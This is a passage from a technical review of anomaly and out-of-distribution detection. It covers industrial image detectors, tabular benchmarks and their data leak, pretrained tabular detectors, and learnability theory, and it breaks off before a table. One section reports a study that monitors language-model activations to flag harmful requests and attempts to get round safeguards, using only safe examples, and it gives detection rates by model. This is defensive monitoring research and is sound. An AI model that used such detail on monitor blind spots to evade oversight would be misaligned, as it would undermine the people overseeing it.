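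The choice of layers again matters more than the scoring rule. With four normal images from VisA, SubspaceAD reached 94.1% using the seven middle layers, 91.9% using the last seven and 89.3% using only the last one. Lendering and colleagues suggest that the deepest layers lose local detail and mainly represent the kind of object shown, which a small defect rarely changes.

Pröll and Hegenbart also tried SubspaceAD with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, in a version smaller than the largest DINOv2. With one normal image from VisA, the newer backbone was worse at detecting defective images (AUROC fell from 92.6% to 90.4%) but much better at marking which pixels were defective (the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 37.0% to 50.2%).

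### One subspace or many

A single subspace has to cover every kind of normal variation that occurs anywhere on the object. If the lettering on a pill varies along some direction in feature space, the subspace must include that direction, so a defect on the smooth part of the pill can change the features along it without adding to the residual. Pröll and Hegenbart's method, LocalSubspaceAD, groups the normal patches into up to 128 clusters and fits a subspace to each. A new patch's score is its smallest residual across these subspaces. A typical local subspace needs only about 312 directions to hold 99% of its cluster's variance, so it allows much less variation than a single subspace for the whole object.

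With DINOv2, LocalSubspaceAD raised the average AUROC by 1.2 points on MVTec, 1.4 on VisA and 1.8 on Real-IAD, a newer and more varied collection. On VisA, the gain was 2.8 points for circuit boards and 2.0 for pictures with several copies of an object, such as a group of candles. For pictures of a single object, LocalSubspaceAD was 0.7 points worse than one subspace, which already reached 97.6%.

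For whole images, the improvement disappeared when all clusters were given the same directions. Replacing each cluster's centre with the overall mean did no harm, so the gap between clusters, which misled a single Mahalanobis distance in the earlier example, explains little of the improvement. Some of the benefit comes simply from having many subspaces. With four normal images, randomly assigned groups of patches produced 0.7 of the 1.2 points that LocalSubspaceAD gained in the same test, although they were less useful for locating defects.

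### What counts as normal variation

The choice of training images can matter as much as the scoring rule. SubspaceAD adds rotated copies of the training images, so the detector treats any orientation as normal. This suits hazelnuts, which can lie at any angle, but not MVTec's transistors, which have a constant orientation in the training data and count as defective when rotated. Lendering and colleagues therefore normally leave the copies out for transistors. When they included them, the AUROC with one normal image fell from 96.6% to 89.1%.

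Like Bauer's method, patch-based detectors can miss logical anomalies. If a transistor is missing, for example, the exposed circuit board can look like any other piece of board.

### Newer industrial test sets

The best detectors have almost nothing left to gain on MVTec. In August 2026, Lendering, Akdag and colleagues (2026), in *ReFP-AD*, compared detectors that use one model for all the categories of a dataset. Two methods that reconstruct features, Dinomaly and INP-Former++, reached 99.7% and 99.8% on MVTec, and both reached 98.9% on VisA. The density-based methods did slightly worse on these two datasets and much worse on newer ones:

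| Detector | MVTec | VisA | Real-IAD | MVTec AD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastFlow | 91.8% | 77.2% | 53.2% | 52.3% |
| CFlow | 89.0% | 88.0% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| HGAD | 98.4% | 97.1% | 82.4% | 62.0% |
| ReFP-AD | 98.6% | 97.3% | 82.5% | 72.4% |

HGAD is a flow whose latent distribution has many peaks. ReFP-AD uses a flow to give DINOv2's patch features a roughly Gaussian shape, then trains a second network to assign each patch an energy, which is low where normal patches are common. The anomaly score is the steepness of the energy at a patch. Without the second network, scoring by distance from the centre of the flow's latent space already reaches 97.5% on MVTec and 96.2% on VisA. The energy helps most with the hardest categories, such as MVTec's screws, where it raised the AUROC from 82.8% to 89.9%.

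ReFP-AD's small lead over HGAD on the older datasets depends on its backbone. With a mid-sized DINOv2 instead of the largest, it reached 97.7% on MVTec and 95.7% on VisA, both below HGAD's scores.

LocalSubspaceAD's 93.0% on Real-IAD, reached with only four normal images per category, is far higher than the scores in the table but isn't comparable with them. LocalSubspaceAD fits a separate model to each category, and Pröll and Hegenbart used images from a single camera angle. CFlow's MVTec average varies widely with such details, from 95.7% in the 73-experiment benchmark to 89.0% when one model covers all categories and 72.5% in the untuned runs by Abu Zaid and colleagues. These differences are many times larger than those between subspace and nearest-neighbour scoring on the same features.

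## Results on tables and on language-model activations

On images, much of a detector's performance comes from its pretrained backbone, and different scoring rules perform similarly on the same features. Tables of measurements usually have no pretrained backbone, so the detector works on the raw columns and the choice of scoring rule could matter more. Language-model activations, the feature vectors a model's layers compute as it processes text, are also learned features, but the network learned them from text instead of images.

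### Six tables

In their 2024 paper, Doorenbos and colleagues compared four detectors on six tables. They put all the anomalies and an equal number of normal rows into a test set, and trained on the remaining normal rows. These are the AUROCs:

| Table | Columns | Isolation forest | Linear invariants | Two nearest neighbours | NL-Invs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid measurements | 21 | 83.8% | 74.9% | 71.9% | 96.2% |
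| Breast cancer | 30 | 86.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accents in speech | 400 | 43.9% | 44.6% | 76.7% | 71.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 93.1% | 96.3% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Space shuttle radiators | 9 | 98.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% | 94.9% |
| Network traffic | 38 | 99.1% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Mean | | 84.1% | 82.9% | 91.4% | 93.5% |

On tables, the non-linear invariants beat the linear ones by 10.6 points on average, compared with 0.7 points on images. Doorenbos and colleagues infer that, for images, the backbone has already made many regularities linear. If so, non-linear functions should help more on a table's raw columns, which no backbone has processed. For example, Kepler's third law, $a^3 = T^2$, is a curve in the raw columns, but taking logarithms gives $3\log a = 2\log T$, which an affine invariant can express.

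The accent table doesn't fit this explanation well. Its 400 columns are features extracted from recordings, not raw measurements, and the linear invariants still scored below chance.

NL-Invs has a higher average than nearest neighbours only because of the thyroid table. On the other five tables, nearest neighbours averages 95.2% and NL-Invs 93.0%. The full NL-Invs score also includes a nearest-neighbour term, and Doorenbos and colleagues do not report table results without it. Some of the test sets are tiny, and the perfect scores on breast cancer come from 20 rows.

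### ADBench and its reruns

For several years, researchers judged tabular detectors mainly on ADBench, which appeared in 2022 with 57 datasets, 47 of them ordinary tables. In the original ADBench experiments, no label-free detector was reliably better than the others. Later papers claimed that their detectors did better on the same tables. In *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, TCCM had the best average AUROC rank among 45 detectors, at 5.7.

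TCCM trains a network $f$ to output $-z$, the step from $z$ to the origin, for every normal input $z$. The anomaly score is $\lVert f(z)+z\rVert$. A network that learned to reverse the sign of every input would detect nothing, so TCCM, like random network distillation, depends on the network not generalising too far beyond normal inputs. Its main practical advantage is speed. On a table with 299,285 rows and 500 columns, scoring took 1.5 seconds, compared with 48,942 seconds for the runner-up, DTE-NP. DTE-NP comes from the theory of diffusion models, but it gives exactly the same ranking as the average squared distance to the nearest training rows.

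In October 2026, Bershtman and Cohen reran many of these detectors on the 47 tables. They also found a leak in ADBench's official code. It duplicates rows in the twelve tables with fewer than 1,000 rows before it splits the data, so most test rows in those tables have an exact copy in the training set. Bershtman and Cohen removed the duplicates. They trained each detector once on normal rows only and once on data that contained anomalies at the table's usual rate:

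| Detector | Clean training data | Contaminated training data |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 85.1% | 73.9% |
| Local outlier factor | 82.9% | 65.4% |
| TCCM | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| Isolation forest | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| Principal components | 76.7% | 72.5% |
| One-class SVM | 75.6% | 70.1% |
| Deep SVDD | 74.7% | 70.9% |

The local outlier factor compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours.

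With clean data, nearest neighbours beat the principal-component detector by 8.4 points, close to their 8.5-point lead over linear invariants on the six tables. On images, neighbours and linear invariants were within 0.3 points of each other when both used the same three levels of a backbone, but that near-tie does not carry over to raw columns. A density model can still match the neighbours. The simple flow that Kim and colleagues tested on the same 47 tables averaged 85.8%, though with a different split of the data.

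TCCM may have dropped from first place because Bershtman and Cohen scaled the data differently. They rescaled every column to run from −1 to 1, while TCCM's developers divided each column by its standard deviation and found that this generally helped.

With contamination, the isolation forest loses only 3 points and moves into first place, while the neighbour score, which treats stored anomalies as normal, loses 11. Deep SVDD and the principal-component detector lose only about 4 points each, but they start from lower scores.

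### Detectors pretrained on synthetic tables

The detectors above start afresh on every table. A pretrained tabular detector learns beforehand, from a very large number of artificial tables, how anomalies relate to normal rows. Marszałek, Kuśmierczyk and Śmieja (2026), in *TACTIC for Navigating the Unknown*, describe a typical design. Their detector, TACTIC, is a transformer that treats each row of a table as one token. It works as follows:

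1. A generator produces an artificial table with known anomalies and divides it into context rows and query rows.
2. The network compares the context rows with one another and each query row with the context. It never sees labels for the context.
3. It outputs the probability that each query row is an anomaly, and training adjusts the weights to make these probabilities more accurate.
4. After many such tables, the weights stay fixed. A developer supplies a real table as the context, and the network scores new rows in a single pass.

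What TACTIC treats as anomalous depends on the generator. In 70% of the artificial tables, the rows belong to several classes, and the generator labels some of them as anomalous. In the other 30%, normal rows come from a mixture of up to 20 Gaussians, and the anomalies are one of three kinds. Local anomalies come from the same Gaussians with five times the variance. Cluster anomalies come from Gaussians with their means multiplied by five. Global anomalies are uniform over a box slightly larger than the range of the data.

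Generating the training anomalies means choosing a distribution for them, as Le Lan and Dinh recommended. Half the query rows in training are anomalous, so an ideal network's odds of "anomaly" equal the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, the optimal score for a density model. The network must infer $p_{\text{in}}$ from the context, while the generator determines what $p_{\text{out}}$ can look like.

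Suppose the normal data is a standard Gaussian in one dimension and the anomalies are local. The ratio is then

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt5}\,e^{0.4x^2}.$$

At $x=3$ the ratio is 16.4, which gives a 94% probability of an anomaly, assuming that half of all inputs are anomalous. If only 1% are, the same ratio gives a probability of 14%. Marszałek and colleagues say an advantage of such probabilities is that they need no separate threshold, but the probabilities depend on the assumed share of anomalies.

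TACTIC had the best average rank on 38 ADBench tables, with both clean and contaminated contexts. Marszałek and colleagues followed the original ADBench procedure, which duplicates rows in small tables, so the leak probably affects some of these results.

FoMo-0D, a 2025 detector, uses a narrower generator. It draws normal rows from Gaussian mixtures and anomalies from the same mixtures with larger variance in some columns.

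Bershtman and Cohen instead start from TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables to predict labels, with no training on anomaly detection. Their method, ZEN, passes the rows through the frozen network and measures nearest-neighbour distances in its last four blocks. It repeats this with random subsets of the columns and averages the results. To limit the effect of contamination, ZEN gives isolated training rows less weight. It divides every distance to training row $i$ by the row's weight $w_i = e^{-\lambda \hat a_i}$, where $\hat a_i$ is a standardised measure of how far the row lies from its own neighbours. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a row with $\hat a_i = 2$ has a weight of 0.37, so a distance of 1 to it becomes 2.7.

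ZEN reached 85.2% on clean data, level with a plain neighbour score on the raw columns, and 79.7% on contaminated data, almost 6 points higher than that score. The pretrained features explain little of this gain, since on contaminated data the plain neighbour score reached 74.1% with TabPFN's features and 73.9% with the raw columns. The column subsets added 1.9 points and some artificial context rows added 0.9, which leaves about 2.8 points for the weights. The weights need no pretrained network and could be used with any neighbour score. FOCUS, the version that also pulls the features towards a fixed centre, reached 85.9% on clean data and 80.0% on contaminated data.

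So far, pretrained features have therefore helped much less on tables than on images.

### Thousands of tables

Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026), in *MACRODATA*, argue that ADBench is too small and too uniform to settle such comparisons. It contains near-duplicate tables, as well as tables that almost every detector solves and tables on which almost all fail. They also suspect that its anomalies mostly resemble Gaussian noise spread over many columns, because DTE-NP, the ordinary neighbour score and FoMo-0D all suit that kind of anomaly and all do well on ADBench. This evidence is indirect, since they infer what the anomalies are like from which methods find them.

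Their replacement, MacrOData, has 2,446 datasets in three parts. OddBench contains 790 real tables in which a column marks some rows with a word such as "fraud" or "failure". Ding and colleagues searched 627 million tables for these and inspected the remaining 2,907 candidates by hand. OvRBench contains 856 real classification tables, with the largest class treated as normal and a sample of the others as anomalies. SynBench contains 800 artificial tables. Real tables were included only if a classifier trained with labels reached an AUROC of at least 60%, which excludes tables whose columns do not reveal the anomalies.

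Ding and colleagues report each method's average result over a range of settings, because a developer without example anomalies can't tune them. They ran every combination of settings for the older methods and five random combinations for the deep ones. The pretrained detectors have no settings to vary.

Averaging over settings prevents researchers from picking a lucky one, but the result depends on which settings they include. For the one-class SVM, a quarter of the settings use a linear kernel, which can only divide the original space with a plane. Another quarter set ν to 0.8, which allows up to 80% of the training rows to fall outside the boundary. A sensible user would avoid both, so the one-class SVM's place in the ranking is probably too low.

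The table shows average AUROC ranks among 14 detectors, where 1 is best:

| Detector | Approach | OddBench | OvRBench | SynBench | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGMM | density | 5.7 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| OutFormer | pretrained | 5.6 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| TabPFN-OD | pretrained, prediction error | 6.1 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| DTE-NP | neighbours | 5.4 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| FoMo-0D | pretrained | 7.0 | 7.7 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
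| Isolation forest | random cuts | 7.4 | 7.3 | 11.4 | 8.8 |
| One-class SVM | boundary | 7.4 | 7.7 | 11.3 | 8.9 |

EGMM averages the log densities of many Gaussian mixtures. OutFormer is a successor to FoMo-0D with a more varied generator.

Ding and colleagues conclude that pretrained detectors are now the dominant approach. Across all the datasets, OutFormer performed significantly better than every other detector in a test that accounts for the size of each difference. It also runs much faster than EGMM. On the real tables, however, its AUROC was not significantly different from that of DTE-NP. On OvRBench, it was also not significantly different from those of EGMM and the ordinary neighbour score. OutFormer's advantage on OddBench is clearer when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, with an average rank of 5.4 compared with 5.8 for EGMM and 5.9 for DTE-NP.

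Results on the artificial tables overstate how well some of the pretrained detectors work. SynBench's Gaussian tables are generated in much the same way as FoMo-0D's training data. OutFormer has an average rank of 1.3 on these tables, but 6.8 on artificial tables where the anomalies break causal links between columns. Four of MacrOData's five authors also developed OutFormer.

Neither NL-Invs nor the Mahalanobis distance is among the 14 detectors, but TabPFN-OD is close to a test of invariants. It uses TabPFN to predict each column from the others and averages the errors. Each error has the form

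$$g_j(x) = x_j - \hat f_j(\text{the other columns}),$$

which stays near zero on normal rows if the prediction is good. It cannot collapse to a constant, because it always changes at a rate of 1 with $x_j$. If arm span and height were two of the columns, one such function would be close to "height minus arm span".

TabPFN-OD's average rank on the artificial tables seems to have depended more on the kind of normal data than on whether the anomalies break a dependence between columns. The results therefore do not show that it is especially good at finding broken regularities. Its rank was 1.6 where the anomalies disrupt the dependence between columns, and 1.4 on similar tables where they are extreme values that roughly preserve it. It was 3.1 where the anomalies break causal links, and 3.3 where they add noise to a variable but leave the links intact. On the Gaussian tables, where the anomalies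 have a larger spread, it was 8.4. This pattern fits Ding and colleagues' explanation that TabPFN's own training data included dependencies like those in the non-Gaussian tables.

All the label-free methods leave room for improvement. A random forest trained with labelled anomalies consistently beat OutFormer on both collections of real tables.

### Activations from safe responses

Developers of language models usually detect unsafe behaviour with classifiers trained on unsafe examples, but these classifiers may miss new kinds of attack. A novelty detector needs only safe examples. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on six language models. They had each model answer a prompt and recorded the feature vector at the last token of the answer, which contains between 1,536 and 4,096 numbers depending on the model.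 They took the vector from one layer in the middle or later part of the network.

The safe data consists of about 206,000 answers per model, including solutions to maths and programming problems, answers to general questions, harmless examples from safety benchmarks and correct refusals of attacks. Chen and colleagues fitted each detector on 80% of these safe answers. The roughly 314,000 unsafe examples cover requests for harmful content, hateful language and attacks meant to get round a model's safeguards. The table gives the average AUROC over these three categories. The supervised probe is a linear classifier trained with unsafe examples.

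| Detector | Ministral 8B | LLaMA3 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-oss 20B | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 89.2% | 91.3% | 91.4% | 84.3% | 90.1% | 75.6% |
| Gaussian mixture | 88.1% | 90.6% | 94.2% | 92.5% | 86.1% | 78.0% |
| One-class SVM | 82.9% | 84.1% | 88.5% | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.6% |
| Deep SVDD | 38.9% | 47.5% | 38.9% | 53.5% | 66.5% | 50.7% |
| FreqMask-KM | 91.4% | 93.7% | 91.5% | 90.0% | 85.6% | 76.2% |
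| LearnedMask-LoRA | 89.6% | 91.2% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 90.4% | 79.4% |
| Supervised probe | 99.3% | 97.2% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98.2% |

The study's new methods, FreqMask-KM and LearnedMask-LoRA, average 90.4% and 90.9% over the five larger models, compared with 90.3% for the Gaussian mixture and 89.3% for the Mahalanobis distance. On images, too, several rules perform about equally well on the same learned features.

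The best label-free detector trails the probe by 3.5 to 7.9 points on the larger models and by 19 points on the smallest. The probe reaches 98.2% on the smallest model's activations, so they do contain the information needed to separate safe from unsafe inputs, but evidently not in directions that stand out when only safe data is available. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the poor results on this model to the quality of its representations.

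The gap is wider at a practical threshold. When each detector is set to flag 5% of safe answers, the probe catches 88% to 96% of the unsafe ones, compared with 36% to 72% for LearnedMask-LoRA and 26% to 64% for the Mahalanobis distance.

### Local sparsity

The new methods rely on the idea that a language model represents concepts as directions in its activation space, and that each text involves only a few concepts. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover these concepts. It expands an activation vector into a longer list of numbers $z$ (here 16,384) and reconstructs the vector from that list. Its training loss penalises the sum of the numbers in $z$, so typically only about 100 are non-zero.

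Chen and colleagues add that similar inputs tend to use the same concepts, which they call local sparsity. For example, answers to programming questions might share one small set of active features, and refusals another. To measure local sparsity, they grouped the safe answers into clusters and counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance in each cluster's most frequently active features. The median across clusters was 22 components for LLaMA3 and 20 for Qwen3, compared with 72 and 43 for all the safe data and all 16,384 features.

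FreqMask-KM divides the safe answers into 50 to 200 clusters and keeps only the features that are most often active across all the safe data. It scores a new input by summing the absolute differences between the input's retained features and those of the nearest cluster centre. LearnedMask-LoRA learns a separate selection of features for each cluster, along with a small adjustment to the autoencoder. Its score is the reconstruction error, so it works much like the detectors that fit a separate subspace to each group of image patches.

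The experiments give only mixed support to the idea that locality makes detection work. FreqMask-KM uses the same features in every cluster. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the most frequent features separately for each cluster, the average over the five larger models fell from 90.4% to 79.0%. The theory of invariants suggests that this happened because selecting a cluster's most frequent features discards those that are always zero within it. Each discarded feature of this kind is an exact invariant of the cluster, and an input that activates it should count as novel.

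Restricting the features raised the AUROC by 11.9 points on GPT-oss and 9.0 on Gemma, but changed it by at most 1.4 points on the other four models. The Gaussian mixture did almost as well without a sparse autoencoder.

### Why one compressed representation failed

Deep SVDD averaged 49% on the five larger models, with a standard deviation of up to 18 points between training runs. CVDD, another one-class method, averaged 69%. Chen and colleagues explain that the relevant directions differ between clusters, so a single compressed representation cannot suit all of them. A network trained to map maths solutions, computer code and refusals to the same point must discard the features that distinguish them, and it may also discard those that indicate unsafe content.

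The Mahalanobis distance also uses one global model for all the safe data, but it averages 89%, so a global model alone does not cause the failure. Unlike Deep SVDD, it keeps every direction in which the data varies and only rescales each one. CVDD also improved, to 81%, when given the sparse autoencoder's features instead of the original activations.

### How much safe data is enough

With thousands of features, one might expect to need an impractical amount of safe data. Chen and colleagues prove a bound for FreqMask-KM. It compares the fitted detector with an ideal one that has the same design but unlimited safe data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of safe inputs on which the two disagree is at most

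$$\eta + L\left(\rho + \sqrt{\frac{2s}{n\pi}}\,\Big(v + B\sqrt{2\log(4K/\delta)}\Big)\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of training inputs, $K$ is the number of clusters, and $\pi$ is the share of the data in the smallest cluster. The local sparsity $s$ is the largest number of retained features that vary within any cluster. $v$ limits the typical distance from a cluster's centre, $B$ limits the largest distance, and $L$ limits how many safe inputs lie near the threshold. The remaining terms, $\eta$ and $\rho$, are clustering errors that the theorem does not bound. With clusters of equal size, the rest of the error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{Ks/n}$, so four times as much data halves it.

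The total number of features $d$ appears only in a second condition, which ensures that the detector selects the right ones:

$$n \ge \frac{8}{\gamma^2}\log\frac{4d}{\delta},$$

where $\gamma$ is the difference in frequency between the last feature kept and the first one dropped. Doubling $d$ from 16,384 raises the required $n$ by only about 5% at $\delta = 0.05$.

The condition on $\gamma$ is much stricter. With about 165,000 training inputs, $\gamma$ must be at least 2.6 percentage points. If the detector keeps 200 features, the average difference between one feature's frequency and the next can't exceed 0.5 percentage points, so the condition probably fails in practice. The theorem also assumes that the sparse autoencoder was trained on separate data, but in the experiments it was trained on the same pool of safe answers. The theorem therefore explains why a detector with many features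 need not fail, but it does not guarantee the measured results. Chen and colleagues also note that local sparsity alone cannot show whether unsafe inputs differ from safe ones.

### What 1% of the labels changed

In a harder test, Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text absent from training: everyday situations to complete and ordinary requests for help. A good safety detector should accept both. FreqMask-KM's AUROC fell to between 26.5% and 75.0%, depending on the model. With its threshold set to flag 5% of familiar safe answers, the detector flagged 12% to 92% of the new harmless text.

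They then gave the detector labels for 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones, and let it use half of the familiar safe answers. The correction replaces the score $s$ in each cluster $c$ with $a_c s + b_c$, where logistic regression fits the two coefficients. In clusters with few labelled examples, the coefficients stay close to those fitted on all the labels together. The coefficients must differ between clusters to change the ranking, because applying the same increasing rescaling to every score preserves the order. For example, if a harmless request scores 9 in one cluster and an attack scores 7 in another, subtracting 5 from every score in the first cluster ranks the attack above the harmless request.

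This works because unsafe inputs and new harmless ones concentrate in different clusters. On each of the six models, half of the unsafe examples lie in two to nine clusters and half of the new harmless ones lie in one to three, with no overlap between the two groups of clusters. After the correction, FreqMask-KM flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless text and had an AUROC of 96.2% to 98.6%, compared with 95.3% to 98.1% for a supervised probe.

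One per cent of this data is still about 3,100 unsafe examples and 540 harmless ones. With only about ten of each, the AUROC was 73.0% to 89.2%. The labelled examples came from the same sources as the test examples, so the experiment shows that the detector can adapt to unfamiliar text once someone has labelled a sample of it. A third, unlabelled kind of harmless text could cause false alarms again.

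## Do these scores measure novelty?

The safety detectors flagged ordinary requests for help because those requests differed from the training data, though not in a way that mattered to the developers. Every AUROC depends on someone's decision about which differences matter, and a label-free detector cannot infer that decision from the training data alone.

### Adding classes to the training set

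Doorenbos and colleagues treat a difference as important if it breaks an invariant. In their experiment with growing numbers of CIFAR-10 classes, described earlier, MahaAD, DN2 and MSCL all became worse at flagging unseen classes, but only MahaAD kept detecting digits and house numbers as well as before. When they repeated the experiment in 2024, MahaAD again kept detecting visually different images, as did the non-linear invariants, while MSCL's detection of them worsened more.

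The first half of this experiment assumes a definition of novelty. Doorenbos and colleagues count the falling AUROC for unseen classes as correct behaviour, but in OpenOOD, the benchmark for classifiers, CIFAR-100 is OOD, so the same fall would be a failure. The fall isn't evidence for invariants either, since DN2 shows it too. A more varied training set leaves fewer unseen images far from every stored example. Nearly everyone would call a digit foreign to a set of photographs, so the second half does test the detectors, but it can't show which definition of novelty is right.

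The formal definition doesn't even guarantee the prediction. Suppose the training pictures show upright triangles, squares and hexagons, and one feature is the number of sides, $s$. The function

$$g(s) = (s-3)(s-4)(s-6)$$

is zero for all three shapes and has a non-zero gradient at each, so it is an exact invariant. For a pentagon it equals −2, which makes the pentagon OOD, although Doorenbos and colleagues would regard it as one more upright shape. No affine function of $s$ is zero for all three shapes, so a linear detector has no such invariant. Whether an unseen class is novel thus depends on how complicated a regularity the developer allows.

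A more informative test would use inputs that are novel under one definition but not another. For example, one could train a detector on many German Shepherds and a few Lundehunds, then check whether it accepts new Lundehunds and still rejects cats.

### The charge that detectors answer the wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, July 2025) directs its main criticism at detectors built on classifiers. Feature-based scores measure whether an input's features are unusual, and uncertainty scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from a different source.

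A ResNet-18 trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy. Its training did not require features that separate dogs from cats, and when it was given pictures of dogs, the two overlapped almost completely in feature space. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 53.7%. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, as confidently as it classified real trucks.

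To look for the same problem in larger networks, Li and colleagues fitted a linear classifier, or "oracle", to labelled features of both in-distribution and OOD images. With ImageNet as the in-distribution data, the hardest OOD set was ImageNet-OOD, which contains images of categories outside the usual thousand. Even with features from the largest DINOv2, the oracle's AUROC was below 95%. They call this error irreducible, but a linear oracle doesn't establish that, because a nonlinear score can separate features that a linear one can't. For example, a nearest-neighbour score can easily distinguish a ring of points from points at its centre, which no straight line can separate.

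They also found that many feature directions are irrelevant to a given task. Using the OOD data to choose between 32 and 256 principal components raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For one vision transformer, the components that helped most with ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and wildlife photographs.

Uncertainty scores can be high for in-distribution images and low for OOD images. Classifiers are unsure about ImageNet photographs that show several objects, and the scores separated these in-distribution images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Classifiers also often made confident predictions on OOD pictures of striped textures. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, a threshold on the highest class probability that accepted 95% of in-distribution images also accepted 66.5% of the OOD images.

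More training data doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues trained the last layer of a classifier with a Bayesian method, which keeps a range of plausible weights instead of a single best set. As the training set grew, the range narrowed and the classifier got worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. With unlimited data, the uncertainty about the weights would vanish, but such inputs would still exist.

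They extend the argument to density models with a simple example in which a better model of the training data is a worse detector. In-distribution and OOD data follow Gaussians with means of 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Ranking by the true in-distribution density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model that wrongly places the mean far below zero ranks larger values as more anomalous and reaches 92.1%.

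### The best replies

Yang and colleagues, who developed CORE, accept part of the criticism. They agree that a score based only on logits cannot detect an out-of-distribution image that the classifier labels confidently. They say that feature-based scores are at least intended to measure whether an input belongs to the training distribution.

The strongest evidence for features comes from backbones trained on a broader set of images than three CIFAR-10 classes. Doorenbos and colleagues point out that failures blamed on pretrained features may come from how a detector processes those features. For example, CFlow failed to detect house numbers with the same ResNet-101 that NL-Invs used successfully. Li and colleagues themselves recommend extensive pretraining over many classes but maintain that it doesn't remove the underlying problem.

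The gain from choosing components required examples of the OOD data that the detector would later face. A detector without those examples can't be expected to make the same choice, whatever its score measures.

In defence of uncertainty, one can reply that an AUROC depends on the order of the scores, not their size. Consider a Bayesian linear regression with prior and noise variances of 1, fitted to the earlier two-feature data with variances of 4 and 0.01. After $n$ training points, the uncertainty about the output at a distance of 1 from the mean is $1/(4n+1)$ along the loose direction and $1/(0.01n+1)$ along the tight one:

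| Training points | Loose direction | Tight direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.50 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 0.000025 | 0.0099 | 396 |

Both values shrink towards zero, but their ratio approaches 400, the ratio of the squared Mahalanobis distances. With more data, this score therefore ranks inputs increasingly like the Mahalanobis distance. For random network distillation, too, only the order of the errors matters. Li and colleagues plotted the highest class probability, which mixes uncertainty about the weights with ordinary uncertainty about the label, so their experiment is weaker evidence against a score that measures only uncertainty about the weights. None of these scores can separate dogs from cats if the two have the same features.

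### When no detector can succeed

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 conference paper on when OOD detection is possible in principle. It defines OOD detection as learnable over a set of situations if a single algorithm, given only in-distribution data, approaches the best achievable performance in all of them as the training set grows.

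When OOD inputs overlap with in-distribution inputs, the training data alone can't always determine which inputs to rank as more anomalous. Suppose in-distribution inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and OOD inputs are spread evenly either between 0 and 1 or between 1 and 2. The training data is the same in both cases. Ranking the lower half as more anomalous gives an AUROC of 75% in the first case and 25% in the second. Every ranking averages exactly 50% over the two cases, because an equal mixture of the two OOD distributions is identical to the in-distribution data.

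Overlap between in-distribution and OOD inputs is a problem for a fixed threshold, even when there is only one OOD distribution. The detector should accept the shared region if OOD inputs are rare and reject it if they are common, but we can't tell from the training data how common they will be.

Keeping the two distributions apart isn't enough either. For example, the in-distribution data could fill a million short intervals between 0 and 1, with the OOD inputs in the tiny gaps between them. A thousand training points would look like points from an unbroken line, so an input from a gap would seem normal. More data would eventually reveal these gaps, but there could always be finer ones.

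Fang and colleagues proved a version of this result for models of limited flexibility. For standard neural networks, they found that detection is learnable in all such separated situations only if the number of possible inputs is finite. CIFAR-10 meets this condition, but it allows $256^{3072}$ possible images.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, removed the restriction on the model and looked for assumptions that make the task possible. They distinguish between an algorithm that succeeds eventually on each distribution and one for which a single sample size is enough for all of them:

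| Assumption | Succeeds eventually | One sample size for all |
|---|---|---|
| The two regions do not overlap | no | no |
| A gap wider than a known distance separates them | yes | yes, if the data lies in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and one density is smooth to a known degree | yes | yes, if the data lies in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and the in-distribution data has a density on a convex region | yes | no |

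When the gap is wider than a known distance $\tau$, their general procedure is a nearest-neighbour detector with $k=1$ that accepts exactly the inputs within $\tau$ of a training example. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. But the required training set can be enormous. If the data fills a 20-dimensional cube with sides of $10\tau$, covering it takes more than $10^{20}$ examples. Real features usually occupy far fewer dimensions than the space they lie in, which may be one reason detectors work better than the worst case suggests. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data and benchmarks have favourable properties of this kind.

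A developer can limit false alarms without assuming anything about OOD inputs. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) notes that ranking an input's score against the scores of held-out in-distribution data gives a test with a bounded false-alarm rate. For example, a detector might flag a new input only when at most four of 99 held-out inputs score at least as high. On average, it would flag no more than 5% of new in-distribution inputs. This guarantee doesn't cover missed OOD inputs, so it holds even for a useless score.

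### Recognising the dataset instead of the novelty

Some developers get around the lack of OOD data by fitting part of the detector to OOD images from the benchmark, then testing it on other images from the same OOD dataset. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, October 2026) shows that a detector can score well on such a test by learning what one particular dataset looks like.

They fitted each detector in two ways. In one, it trained on half of an OOD dataset and faced the other half in the test. In the other, it trained on all the remaining OOD datasets and faced one it had never seen. The difference in AUROC is what they call inflation. The table gives averages over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures:

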